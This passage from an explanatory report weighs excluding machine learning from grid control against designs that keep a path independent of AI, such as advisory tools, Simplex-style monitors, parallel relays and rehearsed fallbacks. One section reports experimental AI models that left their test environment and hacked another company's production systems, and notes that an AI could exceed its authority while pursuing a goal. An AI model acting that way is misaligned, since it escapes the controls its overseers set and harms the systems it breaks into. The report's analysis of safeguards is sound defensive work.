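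A backup control path that relied on the distribution company's private mobile network would have looked independent on a diagram but been open to the same attackers. They entered a wind farm's network from the internet, took over its mobile router, and used that to reach the private network. There they found a controller at the heating plant that still had its default password. The private network was separate from the internet, but its settings let any device on it connect to any other. CERT Polska found this arrangement to be common in Poland and advises plants that don't control such a network to trust it no more than the internet.

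### AI agents that left a test environment

None of these emergencies involved an AI acting on its own. The most relevant incident of 2026 involved AI models doing so, but not on infrastructure. In July OpenAI disclosed that experimental models had left their test environment and hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reason reports that OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" and that the two companies were investigating it together and planned to share more findings.

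Adam Thierer, the critic of kill switch laws, thinks the system did what people had directed it to do and found security weaknesses along the way. This is a fair objection to the idea that the models had turned against their developer. But even if he is right, an operator has reason to worry, because an AI told to minimise outages could also exceed its authority in pursuing that goal.

The incident still falls far short of an AI taking over a grid, because the target was a software company and the models did not control breakers, turbines or relays. The attackers in Ukraine spent months learning how each company operated, and Dragos thought that an attack like Triton would be hard to repeat at another plant. Parts of the Polish attacks required less skill because many of the devices accepted default passwords, which an agent able to break into Hugging Face could presumably try too. Excluding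 AI from infrastructure control would not stop an agent that attacks from outside, but breakers that people can close by hand would help against both human and AI attackers.

Switching off ML inside an organisation might also take longer than its managers expect. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told IT Pro that AI now exists at every level, from phones to data centres, and that people would have to find all of it before shutting it down. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security recommends keeping an inventory of the models that critical processes depend on. Both work for companies that sell security products, but the Facebook case also supports their advice.

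There also appears to be no well-documented case of an ML system's own mistake causing a large power outage. That is only weak evidence of safety, because few utilities let ML operate grid equipment directly. Conventional automation has caused outages, as with Facebook's bug and the false trips in Spain. ML could fail in similar ways, but the historical record gives no usable estimate of how often.

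### An illustrative break-even calculation

Even without such an estimate, one can work out how likely the feared event would have to be for an exclusion to be worthwhile. Suppose that excluding ML adds 2 minutes of interruption per customer each year, from outages that ML would have prevented, but would avert a 14-day outage affecting everyone. Fourteen days is 20,160 minutes.

If the extra interruption is c minutes a year, the averted outage lasts D minutes and its yearly probability without the exclusion is p, the exclusion reduces total interruption when

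p × D > c, or p > c ÷ D.

Here the break-even probability is 2 ÷ 20,160, or about 1 in 10,000 a year. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000, the exclusion avoids an average of about 20 minutes per customer each year and adds 2. If it is 1 in 100,000, the exclusion avoids 0.2 minutes and still adds 2.

Official statistics help show whether 2 minutes is a reasonable figure. The US Energy Information Administration reports that the average American customer loses power for about two hours a year, excluding major events such as hurricanes. Germany's Federal Network Agency reports roughly 12 minutes a year, also excluding extreme events. The countries count interruptions somewhat differently, but those differences are far too small to explain the gap. Two extra minutes would be less than 2 percent of the American total but about 17 percent of the German one. A German utility has few minutes left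 for ML to save, so excluding it would probably add much less interruption there.

The table gives the yearly probability above which an exclusion would reduce total interruption, for several values of both inputs. Six hours is the upper end of the restoration times in Ukraine, but the table assumes that the outage affects every customer.

| Extra interruption per customer each year | Averts a 6-hour outage | Averts a 14-day outage | Averts a 60-day outage |
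|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 minutes (1% of the German total) | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 168,000 | 1 in 720,000 |
| 1.2 minutes (1% of the US total or 10% of the German) | 1 in 300 | 1 in 16,800 | 1 in 72,000 |
| 2 minutes | 1 in 180 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| 12 minutes (10% of the US total) | 1 in 30 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 7,200 |

The result changes by a factor of 24,000 between the bottom left and top right of the table. Someone who fears a two-month collapse and expects ML to save only a few seconds a year could support an exclusion even if the collapse were extremely unlikely. Someone who expects ML to prevent a tenth of American outages and thinks operators could restore power by hand within six hours would need to believe such an event happens every few decades to support one. Much of the disagreement about exclusion comes from these two inputs.

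The share of customers affected matters as much as the length of the outage. If the 14-day outage hit only a tenth of customers, the average customer would lose 2,016 minutes. An exclusion that adds 2 minutes of outage a year for every customer would then reduce total outage time only if the outage it prevents had a yearly probability above about 1 in 1,000.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats every minute without power as equally harmful. For households and hospitals, a minute in the second week of a blackout is much worse than a minute-long outage on an ordinary evening, because backup generators run out of fuel, water pumps stop and food spoils. If each minute of the long outage did ten times as much harm, the break-even probability in the original example would fall to about 1 in 100,000. Some factories are an exception. Even a brief interruption can ruin a whole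 batch, so the first minute may do them the most harm.

It also assumes that excluding ML always prevents the outage. The conventional path may fail, or only shorten the outage. Suppose it works in 60 percent of these emergencies, cutting the outage from 14 days to 2 each time. It then saves an average of 0.6 × 12 × 1,440 = 10,368 minutes per emergency, and the break-even probability rises to about 1 in 5,200 a year. The Triton and Facebook cases are good reasons not to assume a much higher success rate for an untested path.

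Some of the possible harms are not outages. An attack like Triton, if it succeeded, could kill workers at a plant without interrupting its electricity. Officials might let a dangerous AI model continue to do harm elsewhere because they feared that shutting it down would cause a blackout. Counting such harms would justify an exclusion at a lower probability, but there is no agreed way to convert them into minutes of outage.

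The calculation also omits financial costs, because it counts only minutes. A whole-chain exclusion would mostly cost money, since operators could hold larger reserves in place of better forecasts. NESO attributes savings of up to £30 million a year to its solar forecasts, which is roughly £1 per customer if Great Britain has about 30 million electricity customers.

Supporters of ML can make a similar argument about rare disasters. If learned emergency control prevented some large blackouts, excluding it would make those blackouts more likely. Suppose the exclusion averted one 14-day outage every 10,000 years on average but caused another of the same length equally often. It would then have no net benefit to offset the loss of 2 minutes a year. Learned controllers that shed less load in simulations give some reason to take this possibility seriously, although no utility has shown that one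 prevented a real blackout. The p in the formula should therefore be the net reduction in the probability of a long outage, which might be negative.

The hardest problem is that nobody has measured p, and experience won't provide a useful estimate soon. If 100 independent grids ran on ML for five years without the feared event, those 500 grid-years would give 95 percent confidence only that its yearly probability per grid was below 3 ÷ 500, or about 1 in 167. Showing that it was below 1 in 10,000 would take 300 years without the event on any of those grids. Even then the evidence would be weaker than it looks, because grids that use the same model are not independent, and the models would have changed many times by then. Experts can offer estimates, but one who says 1 in 1,000 and another who says 1 in 100,000 would reach opposite conclusions in the original example, and no existing data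 could show which was right.

A utility can avoid part of this problem by comparing the exclusion with a less disruptive precaution. Suppose that excluding ML from control would avert 90 percent of the feared 14-day (20,160-minute) outages but leave customers without service for an extra 2 minutes a year. Keeping ML and maintaining a well-tested conventional path beside it would avert 80 percent, and drills would interrupt service for 0.2 minutes a year. The conventional path is worthwhile if the feared outage has a yearly probability above 0.2 ÷ (0.8 × 20,160), or about 1 in 81,000. Going further to full exclusion would add another 1.8 minutes a year and avert only another 10 percent of the outages, so it is worthwhile only if the probability is above 1.8 ÷ (0.1 × 20,160), or about 1 in 1,100.

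Between those two probabilities, the utility should both maintain the path and keep using ML. That range narrows if the utility neglects the path. If the path would avert only 40 percent of the outages at the same cost, excluding ML becomes the better choice at probabilities above about 1 in 5,600. The case for allowing ML in control therefore depends heavily on whether the utility can build an independent path and keep it working.

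## Designs that use AI and keep an independent path

A utility can run its equipment with ML and still be able to operate or stop it without ML. Engineers have long paired complicated components that they cannot fully verify with simple, verifiable ones. Five such designs suit infrastructure, and each keeps different benefits of ML.

### AI advises and an operator decides

In the most cautious design, an ML program proposes an action, such as rerouting power around an overloaded line, and an operator accepts or rejects it. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* calls this person the "command broker". Its hypothetical example is a generative AI tool that monitors a nuclear plant's safety readings during an accident and works out an acceptable operating range. The tool would advise a qualified senior reactor operator who works next to the control room, but could not act itself.

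This design keeps most of the benefits of AI where a person has a few minutes to decide, including better forecasts, maintenance warnings, fault locations and switching plans. It is far too slow for protection, because a person needs several seconds just to read an alarm.

The operator can still stop equipment without AI if the alarms, screens and command links don't depend on it. A utility can also enforce the advice-only rule physically by sending plant data to the AI over a one-way link. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend one-way transfers for data that has to reach business networks. An attacker who took over an AI program beyond such a link could send the operator bad advice but could not open a breaker.

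The best evidence for this design is that control rooms already use it. British engineers, for example, consulted the new solar forecasts every day for more than two years. The design's weakness is that operators can start approving recommendations out of habit. Suppose 1 in 100 recommendations is harmful and an attentive operator catches 90 percent of those. Then 1 in 1,000 recommendations is harmful and goes uncaught. If years of good advice make the operator less careful and the catch rate falls to 20 percent, 1 in 125 does, though the utility would see no change in its procedures. In a fictional account in *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, operators come to depend on AI tools and eventually let them control the breakers because the tools have proved faster and less prone to error.

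CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, temperature sensors or their own senses. Conventional power-flow software can also check a switching plan before the operator considers it. The software can calculate the load on every line and reject a plan that would put 450 MW on a line rated for 400 MW, but it would not catch a plan that looks safe only because the measurements are wrong.

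### AI helps with the design and fixed logic runs the equipment

Engineers can also use heavy computation in advance to find a good strategy, then install only a fixed table, formula or setting derived from it, so that no learned model runs in the equipment.

The best example comes from aviation, although it doesn't use ML. The US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems, to succeed TCAS, which tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers wrote the TCAS rules by hand. For ACAS X, they described mathematically how two aircraft might move and assigned penalties to collisions and unnecessary alerts. A computer then worked backwards in time steps from the moment of closest approach to find the action with the lowest expected penalty in each situation. This method, called dynamic programming, solves a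 problem that engineers have fully specified, whereas ML fits a model to data. The results are stored in tables, where the aircraft's computer looks up the penalties for its current situation.

In an invented example, a collision has a penalty of 10,000 points and an alert has a penalty of 1. The chance of a collision is 0.008 percent if the system waits another second and 0.002 percent if it alerts the pilot now. The expected penalty is 0.8 points for waiting and 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 for alerting, so the table entry is to wait. A few seconds later, the chances are 0.02 and 0.005 percent. The expected penalty is now 2 points for waiting and 1.5 for alerting, so the entry is to alert. Engineers can inspect any entry and replay millions of simulated encounters before an aircraft carries the table. In such simulations, the developers found that ACAS X reduced both collision risk and needless alerts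 compared with TCAS. The US aviation standards body RTCA published standards for the airliner version in 2018.

A utility could do something similar with the learned load-shedding controllers described earlier. Engineers would study how a controller responds to thousands of simulated faults, then write a rule such as "if voltage stays below 80 percent at two of these three substations for 0.2 seconds, disconnect 70 MW". The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, mentions this practice of extracting knowledge from a model and rewriting it as traditional software. The written rule would probably keep only part of the controller's improvement over today's rules. If the controller shed 26 percent less load than today's rules and the written rule shed 18 percent less,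 the utility would keep about two thirds of the improvement and have a relay that any technician could test.

The equipment runs no ML, so people can stop it without AI. A shutdown-only exclusion or a control exclusion would allow this design, but a strict whole-chain exclusion might not, because ML influenced the settings.

The main limitation is the size of the table. A table that covers five quantities with 20 possible values each has 3.2 million entries, which is manageable. With ten quantities it has about 10 trillion, and a large grid has thousands of voltages and flows. Engineers therefore have to leave most of the grid out of the table, which loses some of the coordination that made the learned controller better. Size is a problem even in aviation, where researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the very large tables of ACAS Xu, the version for drones. This saves memory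 but puts ML back in the running system.

Fixed logic also preserves any error in the model that produced it. A table optimised on the assumption that every Spanish solar farm followed its voltage settings would have been wrong on the day of the Iberian blackout. Engineers have to repeat the optimisation when the grid changes, and they shouldn't use the same one to set both a relay and its backup, because a single mistake could disable both.

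### A learned controller acts within limits that a simpler one enforces

The computer scientist Lui Sha proposed a more ambitious arrangement, the Simplex architecture. An unverified controller runs the equipment until the equipment approaches a state that a simpler controller could not recover from. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes Sha's 2001 paper as presenting a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

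*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting example. One program sorts a list quickly, but nobody has managed to verify it. A small verified program makes sure that the fast program only rearranges the items, and checks that they end up in order. If the answer is wrong or late, a slow verified program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

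Sorting is an easy case because a computer can check the answer directly, but a computer often can't tell whether a control command is the right one. Sha's solution is to check what state the command would leave the system in. The monitor lets the command through if the simple controller could still stabilise the system from that state, and otherwise rejects it.

A storage tank shows why the monitor has to act early. A learned controller adjusts the inlet valve of a tank that overflows at 500 centimetres. With the valve fully open, the level rises by 1 centimetre per second, and the valve takes 60 seconds to close at a steady rate. The fallback controller can only close the valve.

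Suppose the monitor waits until the level reaches 490 centimetres. If the valve is fully open then, the inflow falls steadily to zero over the next minute, and the level rises by another ½ × 60 × 1 = 30 centimetres, to 520. The tank overflows even though the monitor, the fallback and the valve all worked, because the monitor had to act before the level reached 470.

The latest safe moment also depends on the flow. At half flow the valve needs 30 seconds to close and the level rises by only ½ × 30 × 0.5 = 7.5 centimetres. If h is the level and r is its rate of rise in centimetres per second, the fallback can prevent an overflow only while

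h + 30r² ≤ 500.

Control engineers use the term "recoverable region" for the set of states from which the fallback can still recover. A monitor that checks once a second needs a margin of about 2 centimetres to allow for changes between checks. It therefore switches to the fallback at 468 centimetres if the valve is fully open, and at about 490 if it is half open.

A control barrier function enforces the same kind of limit more gradually. Engineers define a quantity b that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and allow only commands that satisfy

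rate of change of b ≥ −α × b,

where α is a constant that they choose. As b shrinks, the system may approach the edge only more and more slowly. Suppose a fast pump fills the tank, so that the flow can change at once. Then b is simply the distance to the rim, 500 − h. With α at 0.01 per second, the level may rise by up to 0.5 centimetres per second when it is 50 centimetres below the rim, and by 0.1 when it is 10 centimetres below. If the learned controller requests 0.8 at 50 centimetres, the filter reduces the command to 0.5 and leaves the controller in charge. With the slow valve, b has to be 500 − h − 30r², and when it reaches zero while the level is still rising, the only permitted command is to close the valve at full speed.

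ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes both techniques and warns against simpler ones. A fixed cap on the controller's output doesn't protect a system with inertia, because the danger depends on the system's current state. A very tight cap may be safe, but then the ML does little more than imitate the cap. Barrier functions are typically conservative too, and they don't steer the system back towards safer states. TR 5469 therefore suggests using them to trigger a conventional stabilising controller where one is available.

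### Evidence for supervised controllers, and where they fall short

The strongest precedent for a supervised controller involves no machine learning. According to Sha, the Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary one based on control laws from the Boeing 747, which airlines had used for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary one can stabilise it. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* describes a similar practice for some extremely high-impact industrial systems, where engineers enclosed complex digital controllers in a simpler logic device that they could test fully.

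Recent trials with learned controllers have used small machines. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) applied the architecture to neural networks controlling a rover and a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor has to keep upright. For the pendulum, they calculated the region from which the safe controller could recover. This was harder for the rover, so they set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles. They report that the fallback prevented faults caused by the learned component. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) used several fallback controllers for a mobile robot and found that the system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

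These results show that the method works when engineers can describe the machine well. Google's cooling software, which checks each learned instruction against limits, is a larger example, but overheating takes minutes, whereas voltage collapse takes seconds. Even people who think highly of ML have reason to want such supervision. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that testing and verification before deployment cannot guarantee that a system will meet only the behaviour its designers anticipated.

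The design keeps much of the benefit of learned control in normal operation, such as lower energy use or steadier levels. How much it keeps depends on how accurately engineers can calculate the recoverable region. Jäger and colleagues point out that Simplex can give the learned controller only as much freedom as the certified region allows. If the tank's engineers didn't measure the flow, they would have to assume the valve was fully open and always switch at 468 centimetres. Nesti and colleagues note that one common method for calculating a system's reachable states scales poorly with complexity, and a regional grid is far more complex than a pendulum.

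Switching can also cause problems. If the monitor returned control as soon as the level fell to 467 centimetres, the learned controller might refill the tank at once, and the valve would open and close all day. Jäger and colleagues report that safety filters can introduce this rapid switching, called chattering. Engineers can reduce it by widening the gap between the levels at which the learned controller loses and regains control, for example by returning control only when the level falls to 440 centimetres.

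Emergency load shedding is a harder problem. The learned controllers from PNNL and Google are useful when the voltage has already dropped and the grid is close to collapse. A cautious monitor would tend to switch to the conventional rule in those same conditions, and the utility would lose the benefit it bought the controller for. The utility could let the learned controller act first and apply the conventional rule a fraction of a second later if the voltage did not recover. Engineers would then have to show that the conventional rule still works after the delay, even when the learned controller has taken a wrong action.

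People can stop a supervised process without relying on AI if the monitor, the fallback and the emergency shutdown all bypass the learned controller. But the process may still need an emergency shutdown more often under the learned controller. If the shutdown system fails 1 time in 100 and the process needed it once a year under the old controller, an uncontrolled accident would occur about once a century. If a learned controller saves energy by running closer to the limits, and the process then needs the shutdown system five times a year, an accident would occur about once every 20 years.

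### A learned relay works beside a conventional one

For protection, a utility can connect an ML relay and a conventional relay to the same breaker. Whether this keeps an independent path depends on the wiring. The following illustration uses invented figures and assumes that the relays err independently. The conventional relay misses 5 percent of faults and trips in 1 percent of harmless disturbances, while the ML relay misses 1 percent of faults and trips in 5 percent of harmless disturbances.

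If either relay can open the breaker, a fault persists only when both miss it, which happens in 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05 percent of faults. The breaker stays closed in a harmless disturbance only when both relays are right, so false trips occur in 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 = 5.95 percent of harmless disturbances. If both relays must agree to open the breaker, 5.95 percent of faults persist and false trips occur in 0.05 percent of harmless disturbances.

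| Arrangement | Missed faults | False trips | Can the ML relay block a trip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional relay alone | 5% | 1% | No ML present |
| Either relay may trip | 0.05% | 5.95% | No |
| Both relays must agree | 5.95% | 0.05% | Yes |

Only the arrangement in which either relay can trip on its own is independent of AI. If the ML relay loses power or an attacker disables it, the conventional relay works as before. When both relays must agree, losing the ML relay blocks every trip. Utilities could still be tempted to require agreement, because false trips are their most common protection error and this would nearly eliminate them.

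Letting either relay trip the line can still do more harm than good. Suppose a line has 10 faults and 100 harmless disturbances a year. Adding the ML relay prevents about 0.5 missed faults a year and causes about 5 more false trips, so it helps only if a missed fault does more than ten times as much harm as a false trip. That is likely in dry grassland and much less likely on a heavily loaded transmission line.

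A stricter threshold improves the trade-off, because the ML relay no longer has to catch the faults that the conventional relay already detects. Suppose engineers set it to miss 20 percent of faults and trip in only 0.5 percent of disturbances. The pair then misses 0.05 × 0.20 = 1 percent of faults and trips in about 1.5 percent of disturbances. Compared with the conventional relay alone, the pair misses 0.4 fewer faults a year and causes about 0.5 more false trips. A mediocre detector can therefore be a valuable addition to a conventional relay, provided that it is good at detecting the faults the conventional relay misses.

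The assumption that the two relays miss faults independently is doubtful, because a broken wire that leaks little current is hard for any relay to detect. In the original example, the conventional relay might also miss every fault that the ML relay misses. The pair would then miss 1 percent of faults, which is 20 times the calculated rate but still much lower than the conventional relay's 5 percent.

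If a utility installs the same model on 500 lines, one unusual disturbance might also cause false trips on dozens of them at once, and the conventional relays could not prevent those trips. A simple counter would limit the damage. For example, after two ML trips in the same area within ten minutes, conventional logic could disconnect the ML relays from their breakers until an engineer reviewed the events. The conventional relays would stay in service throughout.

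The evidence for this design still comes mostly from simulations, in which learned detectors had very low miss rates but produced too many false indications after faults cleared. Manufacturers test conventional relays against common standards before installation, but Oelhaf and colleagues write that there is "no established basis for testing, auditing, or certifying" ML protection. A shutdown-only exclusion would ban the design even when the ML relay cannot block a trip.

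### AI runs normally and operators rehearse without it

In the last design, ML controls equipment on most days, and conventional controllers take over on a schedule. The design suits functions that must continue, such as dispatch and voltage control.

In a useful rehearsal, operators run the grid on the conventional backup controller for a day. The controller first calculates alongside the ML for about an hour, matching its output to the equipment's current position so that nothing jumps at the handover. Operators then disconnect the ML, including its connection to the supplier, and record the voltages, the reserves and anything that stops working. Running the backup only in parallel would reveal a crashed program, but not a broken link between that program and the equipment.

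With one such day a month, the utility keeps about 97 percent of the benefit of ML if the benefit is spread evenly over the year. If all 60 handovers in five years of drills succeed, the utility could also be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 20 would fail under similar conditions.

The conditions in which drills are held are the weak point, because managers will prefer mild Sundays, when little can go wrong, but operators may need the backup on a freezing evening. Without ML forecasts, an operator needs extra reserves, which it can easily buy on a mild day but may not find at the winter peak. A utility that relies on this design therefore has to keep enough equipment available to run without ML on a difficult day, even if ML would allow it to retire some. It should also hold some drills in each season and use a simulator for conditions too dangerous for a live drill.

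Regular drills helped Facebook recover, but nobody had rehearsed losing one of the things it depended on. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them, which would give a utility a list of what to disconnect. But neither the agencies nor TR 5469 cite a public trial on a grid that normally runs on ML and regularly switches to conventional control, so the support for this design comes from other fields.

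### What functional-safety standards allow

Functional safety is the engineering of systems that must work correctly to prevent harm, such as emergency shutdowns. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is the most detailed international document on AI in such systems, but as a technical report it offers guidance, not requirements. It notes that mature functional-safety standards don't yet cover AI and that some forbid it.

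TR 5469 prefers an architecture that can tolerate a failure to relying only on better AI. Engineers can back up the ML with something that uses no AI, such as another controller or simply cutting the power, confine the ML with a supervisor, or have several ML models vote. They can also combine these options. Voting among ML models may reduce errors, but it does not create a path independent of AI.

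The report also sorts uses of AI by how closely they touch a safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Likely example among the five designs |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes automated decisions within a safety system | An ML relay that can trip a breaker |
| B1 | Helps develop a safety function that then decides automatically | ML used to find fixed relay settings |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A learned controller that changes how often a shutdown system has to act |
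| D | Separated well enough to have no effect on the safety function | An adviser that receives data over a one-way link, if operators don't rely on it for safety |

The levels come from TR 5469, and the examples are plausible interpretations of them. Levels A2 and B2 cover uses where the AI makes no automated decisions.

TR 5469 then divides the technology into three classes. Engineers can assess Class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, nobody knew of adequate methods when the report came out in 2024. Deep learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III. At level D, engineers can apply existing safety concepts to any class, even to a model that keeps learning in use, but at every other level they have no accepted way to assess a Class III model.

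If a learned voltage controller affects how often protection has to act, it is at level C, and a Class III model would not qualify. This holds even though a utility might argue that the controller isn't part of the protection system and so needs no safety assessment. The surest way to use a powerful but opaque model is therefore to separate it thoroughly from the safety function, which is close to what people who want an AI-independent path are asking for.

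Standards bodies are turning parts of this guidance into requirements. IEC 61508 is the main international standard for electronic safety systems. According to the British standards body BSI's page *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the draft third edition applies to Class I software. It applies to Class II software only together with the additional requirements of a planned specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The scope has no equivalent provision for Class III software, although it allows engineers to rate the hardware that runs it. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* indicates that the edition should appear in early 2027.

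The planned specification also covers conventional safety functions that guard a system using AI, according to a summary of its first part by DIN, the German standards body. The third part will contain worked examples. The comment period on that part's committee draft ended on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. A utility that wants to install a learned relay today therefore has architectural advice but no finished international specification to certify the relay against.

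Nuclear regulators appear to favour a similar division of labour. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering, reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in its 2024 assessment of gaps in its rules, expects physics-based models in safety-significant roles. The paper's own system places learned agents under a rules engine, which can fall back on a validated solver.

### When the safeguard shares equipment with the AI

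Critics can object that these designs are not independent in practice. If the learned controller and its monitor read the same sensor, use the same network and come from the same supplier, one fault or one attacker may defeat both.

If the tank's level sensor sticks at 400 centimetres, the learned controller keeps filling the tank. The monitor reads the same sensor and calculates that there is plenty of room, so the fallback never takes over. Better verification of the monitor's software would not help, because its calculation is correct for the reading it receives.

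A second sensor of a different type, such as a mechanical float that closes the valve by itself, would make overflows much rarer. If the main sensor sticks once in 50 years on average, the tank without a float overflows about that often. Suppose the float also fails once in 50 years and workers test it yearly. The chance that it has already failed when the main sensor sticks is about 1 percent, so the tank overflows about once in 5,000 years. If one in ten of the main sensor's failures has a cause that also disables the float, such as frost or a faulty batch of parts, the tank overflows about once in 460 years, which is still far less often than without the float.

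Copies of the same software give much less protection, because a systematic software fault affects every identical copy. *GURU*, citing Liu and Ma (2026), reports that such faults are the dominant common-cause concern in digital nuclear controls, and that different designs are the established defence. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the same point about learned components and recommends different algorithms or types of sensor. TR 5469 adds different teams, training data, labelling methods and hardware. It also allows engineers to build the monitor itself with AI if they can justify its independence from the main system. Such a monitor may improve safety, but the utility would still need another path without AI.

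Nesti and colleagues save space by running their neural network and safety software on one chip, separated by a small program called a hypervisor. The safety side handles the sensors and motors, so a crash or cyberattack on the neural network's side shouldn't disable the fallback. A failure of the chip, its power supply or the hypervisor could still disable both. That compromise makes sense on a rover, where weight and power matter, but a utility has less reason to make it because a substation has room for a second computer.

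Under Sha's conditions for Simplex, which engineers can check, faults in the complex controller must not be able to corrupt the simple one, and the simple one must always run in time and work correctly despite the faults that the designers have listed. A learned controller that fills the network with messages would violate the timing condition even without changing the simple controller's code. Information can safely pass from the simple controller to the learned one. *Synergistic Simplex* describes a variant called Neural Simplex, in which this reduces unnecessary switching. Passing information the other way needs much more care, because the simple controller could come to depend on it.

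Complete separation is impossible, since the relays in the voting example share a breaker and both tank controllers use the same valve. If the valve sticks, neither controller can move it. Utilities have to decide which shared parts are worth duplicating, and a second valve or breaker may improve safety more than an additional software check.

Engineers can also test the independent path directly by switching off every ML component, disconnecting the supplier's network, blocking the usual maintenance accounts, and then trying to trip the equipment and run it. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, so this test could reveal dependencies that no diagram shows. To guard against a bad update, the utility should avoid updating the ML and its fallback on the same day, even if both come from one supplier.

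### The five designs compared

A utility can combine these designs, for example by putting a learned controller under a conventional monitor and rehearsing the fallback every month. The answers in the third column apply to an independent path with its own sensors, power and communications.

| Design | Gain it keeps | Can people stop equipment without AI? | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
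| AI advises, operator decides | Forecasts, maintenance warnings, switching plans | Yes | Daily use of solar forecasts in Britain's control room | Approval becomes routine; too slow for protection |
| AI helps with design, fixed logic runs | Part of the benefit of better strategies, at full speed | Yes, no ML is running | ACAS X, which used optimisation and not ML | Tables can't cover a large grid and preserve modelling errors |
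| Learned controller within enforced limits | Most of the gain in normal operation | Yes, if the monitor and fallback bypass the ML | Boeing 777, without ML; laboratory tests by Nesti and colleagues and Jäger and colleagues | Recoverable region is hard to calculate; ML may lose control in emergencies |
| ML relay beside a conventional one | Detection of faults that the conventional relay misses | Yes, if either relay may trip; no, if both must agree | Simulated detectors | More false trips, possibly on many lines at once |
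| AI runs normally, with rehearsed conventional operation | Nearly all of the gain on ordinary days | Yes, and operators can also keep the service running | Facebook's recovery drills, without ML | Drills on easy days may not prepare operators for hard ones |
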